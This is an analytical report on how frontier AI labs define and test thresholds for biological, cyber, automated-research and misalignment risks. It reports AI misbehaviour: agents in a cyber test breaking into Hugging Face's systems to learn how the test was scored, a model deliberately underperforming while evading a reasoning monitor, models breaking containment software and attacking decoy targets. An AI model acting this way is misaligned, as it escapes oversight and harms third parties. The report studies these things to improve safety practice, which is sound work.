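### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, made this complaint about the whole industry in June 2025. Companies were publishing strong results and concluding that their models were safe, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI never said what result would change its mind about o3. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key bottlenecks, but the scores it published came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

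Anthropic disclosed the most, but Stein-Perlman still criticized it for listing cut-offs without explaining what they meant or which tests the decision rested on. He called the cut-offs for the uplift trial and the 33 knowledge questions absurd. The second criticism is easy to understand, because Anthropic treated outdoing experts on 17 of the 33 questions as well below the level of concern. A model with that result roughly matches experts, and the novice in the threat model lacks expert knowledge. Stein-Perlman also noticed that when Anthropic tested the previous model, it dismissed the general laboratory questions as saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. With Claude 4, it reported that the models were below the cut-off on those questions and didn't repeat the warning.

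A model can beat experts on written tests and still add little danger if the real barriers are manual skill and laboratory access. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters, and that it relied on a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from trial results. The Frontier Model Forum holds that no single test can establish whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that it is still unclear which combination of evidence would.

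That reply gives a reason why a high score might be harmless, but a company should still explain which result would worry it. Stein-Perlman asked for little more than that, and thought it should be easy. A company that believes bench skill is the barrier could say so and name the laboratory finding that would change its view. Ho and Berg, who were more sympathetic, also found that the reports left out details that would have been safe to publish, such as the range of the uplift scores. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and couldn't rule it out.

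### When the safeguards have to carry the argument

By late August 2025, Stein-Perlman was reporting that companies had changed their case for safety. Until that May, they had claimed that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Now Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their strongest models might be able to help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. They argued instead that extremists couldn't get that help, because filters would block it in the product and security would keep them from stealing the weights and running the model without filters.

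A capability score contributes little to that case. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) illustrated this in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* with models that were already old at the time. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 percent of questions correctly on a standard test of hazardous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Bowen and colleagues want companies to publish results from before and after safeguards are added, since either alone can hide a problem. For example, a weak model may look safe with filters that would fail on a stronger one.

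According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos. With the safeguards off, both would get the same score on any capability test, so whether they are fit for release depends on Fable's filters and the vetting of Mythos applicants.

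Safeguard tests also depend on how well testers can elicit harmful answers. Red-teamers who can't get past a filter may be less skilled or less patient than the people who will try after release. There is less published evidence on safeguards than on capabilities. Stein-Perlman credited OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, with a reasonable outline of their filters and decent evidence of robustness, but not a full argument for safety. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters. xAI reported that its model answered 0 percent of harmful requests, or 1 percent under a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman doubted these figures because the model would answer direct questions about a known chemical weapon, but he allowed that xAI might have kept its filters narrow on purpose.

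He was more worried about theft. He thought models of the time needed level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. Google DeepMind claimed level 2, and he believed the claim but considered that level inadequate. Anthropic claimed protection against organized criminals and corporate spies, but about a week before activating ASL-3, it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard had to cover. Anthropic argues in its changelog that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological threat involves large numbers of users, who are more likely to get unfiltered access through a jailbreak that works on everything than through a stolen model. This is a fair account of which route is likelier, but the timing of the change makes it less persuasive.

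The most visible changes to safeguards in 2026 have been to how much they block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. That figure measures how much less often the filter gets in the way of users. The safety argument depends on how many dangerous requests still get through, which the figure doesn't measure.

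Anthropic's policy contains one testable safeguard target. Its plans for the automated-research threshold include the aim that internal red-teamers find more potential jailbreaks than all participants in its bug bounty programs combined. OpenAI's public comparisons are looser. Its *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves open whether either model is safe enough. On capabilities, Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, claim that models can now beat experts at laboratory troubleshooting, citing SecureBio's pre-release test of Astra. Such a finding would have been alarming in early 2025, but it now has little bearing on whether a model is released.

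Real misuse also provides evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The case shows that monitoring can catch such users, but not how many it misses. The blocked users were trained scientists, whereas the 2025 thresholds at issue in the Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent decisions concerned beginners.

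### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic now assumes that its strongest models can help beginners with known weapons, a level it calls CB-1. The open question at each release is whether the model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In the 2025 policy, the higher threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Since May 2026, it has covered models that can substitute for scarce specialists.

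That difference mattered almost immediately. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the 2025 wording, that finding would have met or nearly met the threshold. Under the new wording, a model can greatly help a capable team and stay below the threshold, as long as it doesn't replace the specialist.

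Anthropic said it made the revision to better track the threat of concern, and scarce expertise is a sensible thing to track. The company also did not use the finding to justify light protection. Fable 5 launched with nearly all of biology blocked, so users got something like the wider filters planned for CB-2 without a CB-2 finding. That outcome is reassuring, but it means the threshold mattered less to the decision than the policy suggests.

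No single test or published score determines whether a model reaches CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, still listed two biology uplift trials, but by then the company's policy no longer specified which evaluations would decide. In July, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2 and kept the existing protections, reasoning that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

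*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of that last decision, agrees with the conclusion but raises concerns about the evidence. Most of the case rests on human experts who found the model's strategic judgment and ideas lacking. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The review also suspects weak elicitation in an automated task on designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model got a million tokens of text, worth about $50. The review estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At the review's own figure for expert pay, $150 to $250 an hour, they had 6 to 15 times as much, not counting the graphics processor that the model could use.

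Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams worked with the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. In the first, 13 of the 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days (120 hours at eight hours a day), up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

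Mowshowitz agrees that this falls short of CB-2, and asks what higher number would have crossed it. The feasibility score would be an obvious candidate for a cut-off announced in advance. Currently, each model's results are mostly judged against the previous model's. Anthropic recognized the problem with this in 2025. Its test of creative biology had no clear passing score, so the company compared the new models with Claude Sonnet 3.7. It declined to treat the test as strong evidence for a rule-out, and warned of a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold. The estimate of working days saved has since risen by almost 80 percent from one model to another, with no published level at which it would be too high.

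## The tests behind decisions on cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to test for than biological weapons because testers can let a model attempt the dangerous act itself. A laboratory can install a current web browser on its own machine and see whether a model breaks into it, but nobody would ask volunteers to make a pathogen. OpenAI ran tests like this before announcing on September 1, 2026, that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

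OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws. It reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. As in biology, the framework gives no figure for either level.

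### From 27 percent to a retired test

Before 2026, the public could follow OpenAI's progress in cyber mainly through capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, GPT-5 scored 27 percent on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. OpenAI called the newer model "very capable" but placed it below High. It reached the same conclusion about that model's successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, in nearly the same words.

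GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high'". But in the system card, OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and was treating it as High because it could not rule this out.

Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, describes High in its *Model Evaluation* as a cautious posture that "canary thresholds" may trigger, which suggests that OpenAI had warning scores of some kind. Irregular also found that the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks with many steps. The High rating could still be correct, because a model can also reach it by automating the search for flaws. But an outsider comparing GPT-5.2-Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex can't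 identify a score that crossed a threshold from one model to the next.

By the time OpenAI tested Astra, it had retired both its internal capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench, which it had also used for High, because models had saturated them. This was reasonable, since a company that already treats its models as High needs tests hard enough for Critical. But readers can't compare Astra with GPT-5 on the exercise that first showed how fast the models were improving. CyScenarioBench comes closest to a continuous series. GPT-5.3-Codex completed no scenario in February, and Astra solved nine out of ten at least once by September. If Irregular kept the scenarios about the same, models went from solving none of them to solving nearly all in seven months.

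### What the testers found in Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combines automated tests, assessments led by OpenAI's experts, and results from Irregular. The percentages in this table come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives the same Astra scores for ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
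|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in a browser engine into attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, newer version | The same, with flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into attacks, 869 challenges | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, first attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
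| Sandbox Bench | Break through software like that used for containment | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is less informative than it looks. The model got it even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so this test is saturated too. OpenAI also suspects that Astra remembered some of the answers. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

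OpenAI therefore built the newer version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 100 to 39 percent, because the scoring also changed. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely, and partial credit for progress. The newer figures are for complete successes. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which is closer to the definition of Critical than anything the benchmark was designed to measure.

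The expert-led assessments tested the definition most directly. OpenAI's staff gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate assessment, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

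### How much rested on judgment

The system card's text gives no cut-off scores for the cyber tests, though it does for biology, including for the Critical level. In one of the four biological tests for Critical, a model has to predict how well altered virus shells will assemble. The cut-off is a correlation of 0.600 with laboratory results, and Astra scored 0.528. It also missed the cut-offs on the other three, which OpenAI set partly by surveying 14 outside experts. OpenAI describes all of these numbers as preliminary, but a reader can use them to see why it didn't place Astra at Critical in biology. Without cut-offs for cyber, a reader has to trust OpenAI's judgment that the results there meet the Critical level.

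A missing cut-off does less harm when the finding is positive. Astra did what the definition describes, on real software and without expert help, and no argument about scoring can undo that. The judgment lies in the word "many". The expert-led assessments report success on one browser and one operating system. If those were the only two targets and OpenAI had picked them at random, two successes would still be consistent with a fairly low true success rate:

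p² = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.22

The targets weren't a random sample, and OpenAI said only that it ran "several" such assessments, so even this figure is generous. Irregular found that Astra's successful attacks used unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it saw no success against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. With only seven challenges, though, a success rate of up to about 35 percent is still possible by the method used for Larkfield's networks. Irregular and OpenAI may also have meant different things by "hardened", or given the model different amounts of time.

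OpenAI's conclusion is still well supported, because Astra found previously unknown flaws in so many kinds of software. The lack of a cut-off will matter more for a model that does slightly worse than Astra. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which could solve 34 of the FrontierCyber challenges, as High, and Astra, which could solve 86, as Critical. Nobody outside the company can say how OpenAI would rate a model that solved 60. OpenAI could have announced in advance that a working attack on the current release of a major browser, made without expert hints, would count as Critical. That threshold would have been testable without telling attackers anything useful.

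Low scores will also be harder to trust. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform and hide it. Such a model could fail a cyber test on purpose, but Astra's successes can't have been faked this way.

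### Twenty-seven days from warning to release

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical, citing a few days of internal tests and expert assessments but no scores. Without waiting to be sure, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent.

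On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company planned to change the framework. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, designated Astra as Critical on September 1, and released Astra on September 3.

It is hard to tell how much of this followed from the threshold, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in. In its September account, OpenAI links the two-week pause to the break-in. The measures it ties most clearly to the August 7 finding are the restrictions on Astra and the extra monitoring. Monitoring takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of the amount used by the model activity it covers.

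OpenAI's framework calls for a full halt at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI never announced one. Until September 1 it had said only that Astra might be Critical, and by the time it confirmed that Astra was, it already considered the safeguards good enough for release. A halt that starts only when the company confirms a Critical finding has no effect if the company has already decided that its safeguards are adequate. The rule would be stronger if the halt began as soon as the company could no longer exclude the possibility that a model had reached the threshold.

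In December 2025, Axios had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. OpenAI's framework doesn't go that far. It bases the level on what a model can do without safeguards, and allows release if the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. OpenAI offered several kinds of evidence that they did:

- Astra by itself refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
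- Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.
- OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that drew out help with exploits, and it added protections against them.
- In its standard form, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a demonstration exploit. For vetted defenders in a program called Daybreak Blue, it completed 92 percent.

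None of these figures has a stated threshold that would have blocked Astra's release. The last comparison also shows how important vetting is, because anyone admitted to the program can use most of the ability that led to Astra's Critical rating. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, another product for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company reached a similar arrangement by offering Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations. This may protect users about as well as a threshold would. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to announce that a model has become dangerous in this area, or to slow development when one has. Google DeepMind's framework covers cyberattacks, but its alert threshold is as vague as the one for biology, so an outsider would find its decision as hard to predict as OpenAI's.

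### When the test itself is the danger

Frameworks mostly treat testing as a safe step before the decision about release. In July 2026, agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Astra took no part. The harm didn't require a malicious user or a released product.

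Capability tests make this kind of accident more likely, because testers give the model tools and switch off protections that would interfere. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the model was more dangerous during testing than it would have been after release.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company also hadn't monitored the model because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This reasoning is circular, since OpenAI decided how carefully to supervise a test of the model's ability by guessing at that ability.

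The Preparedness Framework anticipated part of the problem, warning that a model able to get around sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. But at the High level, it requires safeguards against misaligned behavior only for "large-scale internal deployment", which doesn't clearly include a test. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools. Staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, makes containment during research the first of three stages of protection. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes outside groups that now examine OpenAI's monitoring.

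A sensible rule would be to contain every test as if the model were going to pass it. Larkfield's sealed laboratory, for example, would have to hold a model that could breach all twenty networks, even if the engineers expected it to breach none. Containment gets harder as models improve. In Sandbox Bench, Astra broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on this software alone, because further layers surround it.

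OpenAI has also turned the incident into a propensity test. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test the agents had been taking, and added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Astra is the more capable attacker, so it would rank as the more dangerous of the two under a framework with only capability thresholds, even though only GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the behavior behind the break-in in this test.

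## Automated AI research and misalignment, where few tests are decisive

OpenAI could test Astra's hacking skills by giving it a real browser to break into. No similar experiment is possible for automated AI research, because the danger is how fast a whole company improves its models. That pace becomes clear only over many months, when the models responsible have long been in use. Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is hard to test because testers need to know how the model would act on the rare occasion when it could do lasting damage, and they can't safely create a real one. Much of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, because it has a threshold for each danger and publishes unusually detailed reasoning about both.

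### From nine-fold to eighty-one-fold

Anthropic's threshold covers automated research in any field where sudden progress could disrupt international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now the company assesses only AI research. It considers AI research easier to measure and dangerous enough by itself, because faster AI progress would bring every other threat sooner.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic would treat the threshold as met in either of two situations. One is replacement: its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

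- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, so that the trend will probably lead to still faster progress.

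Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Gains multiply from year to year, so the doubled rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year, not 2 × 9 = 18.

Doubling every researcher's productivity wouldn't achieve this. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, estimates how much faster research labor would have to become. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up the researchers alone has a limited effect. If labor and experiments matter about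 equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. She puts the speed-up in algorithmic progress at two to three times, so labor would have to speed up four to nine times. She raises this to roughly ten because good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and she calls the figure very uncertain.

### Three definitions in five months

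In 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds. The lower one came closer to something a tester could try, since a model reached it by being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The higher one covered dramatic acceleration. As Williams and Freund describe, version 3.0 replaced both in February 2026 with a single threshold, a model that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic had also committed to writing a full case on misalignment once a model could do the entry-level job, and it dropped that commitment too.

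Readers soon noticed that the new sentence was ambiguous. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant doubling progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The company called this a clarification, but Cotra estimates that the speedup researchers would need differs by about a factor of five between the two readings.

In the July revision, Anthropic addressed a harder case, in which progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to that pace. Half of the progress then depends on AI. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, since the trend might continue instead of accelerating. Anthropic also wrote in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

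The July wording makes the threshold easier to measure, because a company can look up how fast its models used to improve but can only guess how fast they would have improved without AI. But it also makes the threshold harder to reach, because a company could hand most of its research to models and stay below it as long as the overall pace held steady. The definition also took three forms between February and July, so it can hardly serve as a cut-off fixed in advance.

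### Surveys, shares and benchmarks

In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the entry-level researcher's job, but conceded that this assessment was more subjective than it would like. The broader argument about automated research in that month's risk report rested largely on unpublished tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

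Surveys of how much AI speeds people up are no more conclusive. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3, while Anthropic's tests of AI research skills were close to saturation. The figures come from a LessWrong thread by the user wunan, where commenters doubted them, partly because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. For Mythos, Anthropic reported a gain of 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward interpretation, that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. By October 2026, staff voting with emoji in informal polls put the gain at about 12 times.

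Anthropic hasn't published a cut-off for its surveys. Cotra's rough figure of ten would be a natural one if the answers were accurate, with 2 and 4 well below it and 12 above, but emoji votes aren't a sound basis for a decision.

Another measure, the share of research that the model leads, bears most directly on the replacement condition. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. However, Claude still worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic hasn't said what share would count as replacement, and a model could lead most projects while still depending on a few people for important decisions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026)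 quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which near-full automation is plausible by the end of 2027.

Google DeepMind tracks its progress with an internal capability index. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. Under Anthropic's July wording, a steady index would mean that the threshold hadn't been met, however much of the work AI was doing. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. His statement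 may be compatible with the reported steady rise, but outsiders would need the index itself to check.

Independent groups can at least run their tests without a company's internal records. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year:

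2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

This shows how quickly the models are improving, but a constant doubling time, however short, means the pace is steady. To show that Anthropic's acceleration condition had been met, METR would have to find that the doubling time had halved from its level before AI contributed much to research, and that AI's contribution was a plausible reason.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests a skill closer to research itself, choosing which experiments to run. On eight open-ended tasks, models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. A company could take a result like this as a warning that replacement is getting closer. But no company, including Anthropic, has published a score on either METR's horizon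 or *TasteVal* at which it would treat the automated-research threshold as reached.

Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding responses. These measures are obvious candidates for such thresholds. For example, a certain score on *TasteVal* could trigger closer monitoring before research had doubled in speed, and no one would have to prove that it had.

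### The factor of two

Of these quantities, only the pace of progress has a published cut-off, which is twice the earlier rate. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also that a figure above two was plausible.

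METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The results below come from Brinsa and from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Under 2 |
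| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Judgment of most of METR's team, from all the evidence | About 2 |

Members of the team wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. In Anthropic's own example, a year at 1.3 times the normal pace would bring a 17-fold gain (9 to the power of 1.3), and a year at 3 times the normal pace would bring a 729-fold gain.

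Anthropic's policy sets a numerical threshold but doesn't specify an index, a method of analysis or how much uncertainty is acceptable, and whether progress crosses the threshold depends on those choices. The baseline also affects the result. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI. Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly for part of METR's baseline period, which may make the later increase look larger.

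The condition about causes is easier to meet because it requires only that automation plausibly played a large role. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI.

Informed readers have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who didn't see the unredacted report, thinks that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes, so there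 is little difference between being about to meet the threshold and having met it.

Outsiders can't settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. That is a real reason for secrecy, particularly if speed is the danger. But nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate this factor of two, whereas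 xAI's limit on lying, despite its faults, used a benchmark that anyone could rerun.

If Anthropic declares the threshold met, its plan includes ambitious security projects, detailed logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and external review of its risk reports. It had already launched the security projects by April. The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay would then last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

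### Misalignment and the move to written arguments

Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. The systems must also be autonomous and deceptive enough that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The most immediate case is a model working inside an AI company, where it could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

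A model that could do this may never try, so the risk depends on its propensity to do so, and a low rate of bad behavior is hard to measure. Suppose a model would commit sabotage in one out of every 100,000 working sessions. By the rule of thumb used for Larkfield's networks, testers would need about 300,000 sessions without an incident to rule out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence. The result would hold only if the model behaved the same way at work as in tests, and models can often tell tests from real work.

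Anthropic responded with written arguments about the risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025 and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". They wrote it as practice for obligations that might apply later. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing such a report for every future model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not rely solely on its judgments about the research threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed two versions of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extends this kind of assessment to several companies, covering the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

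Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its misalignment case, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment that is both unknown and present in nearly all situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports the last of these claims with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each line of evidence alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

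Whether weak evidence adds up to a strong conclusion depends on whether it could all be wrong for the same reason. As an illustration, suppose that there is a 20 percent chance of hidden misalignment to begin with, and that each of the four lines of evidence would miss half of all misaligned models but never accuse a sound one. If they fail independently, the remaining chance is

(0.2 × 0.5⁴) / (0.2 × 0.5⁴ + 0.8) ≈ 0.015

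or 1.5 percent. If the same models escape all four, perhaps because they hide their aims well, it is 11 percent. The eight-claim structure lets a critic ask this question, which a single alignment score wouldn't.

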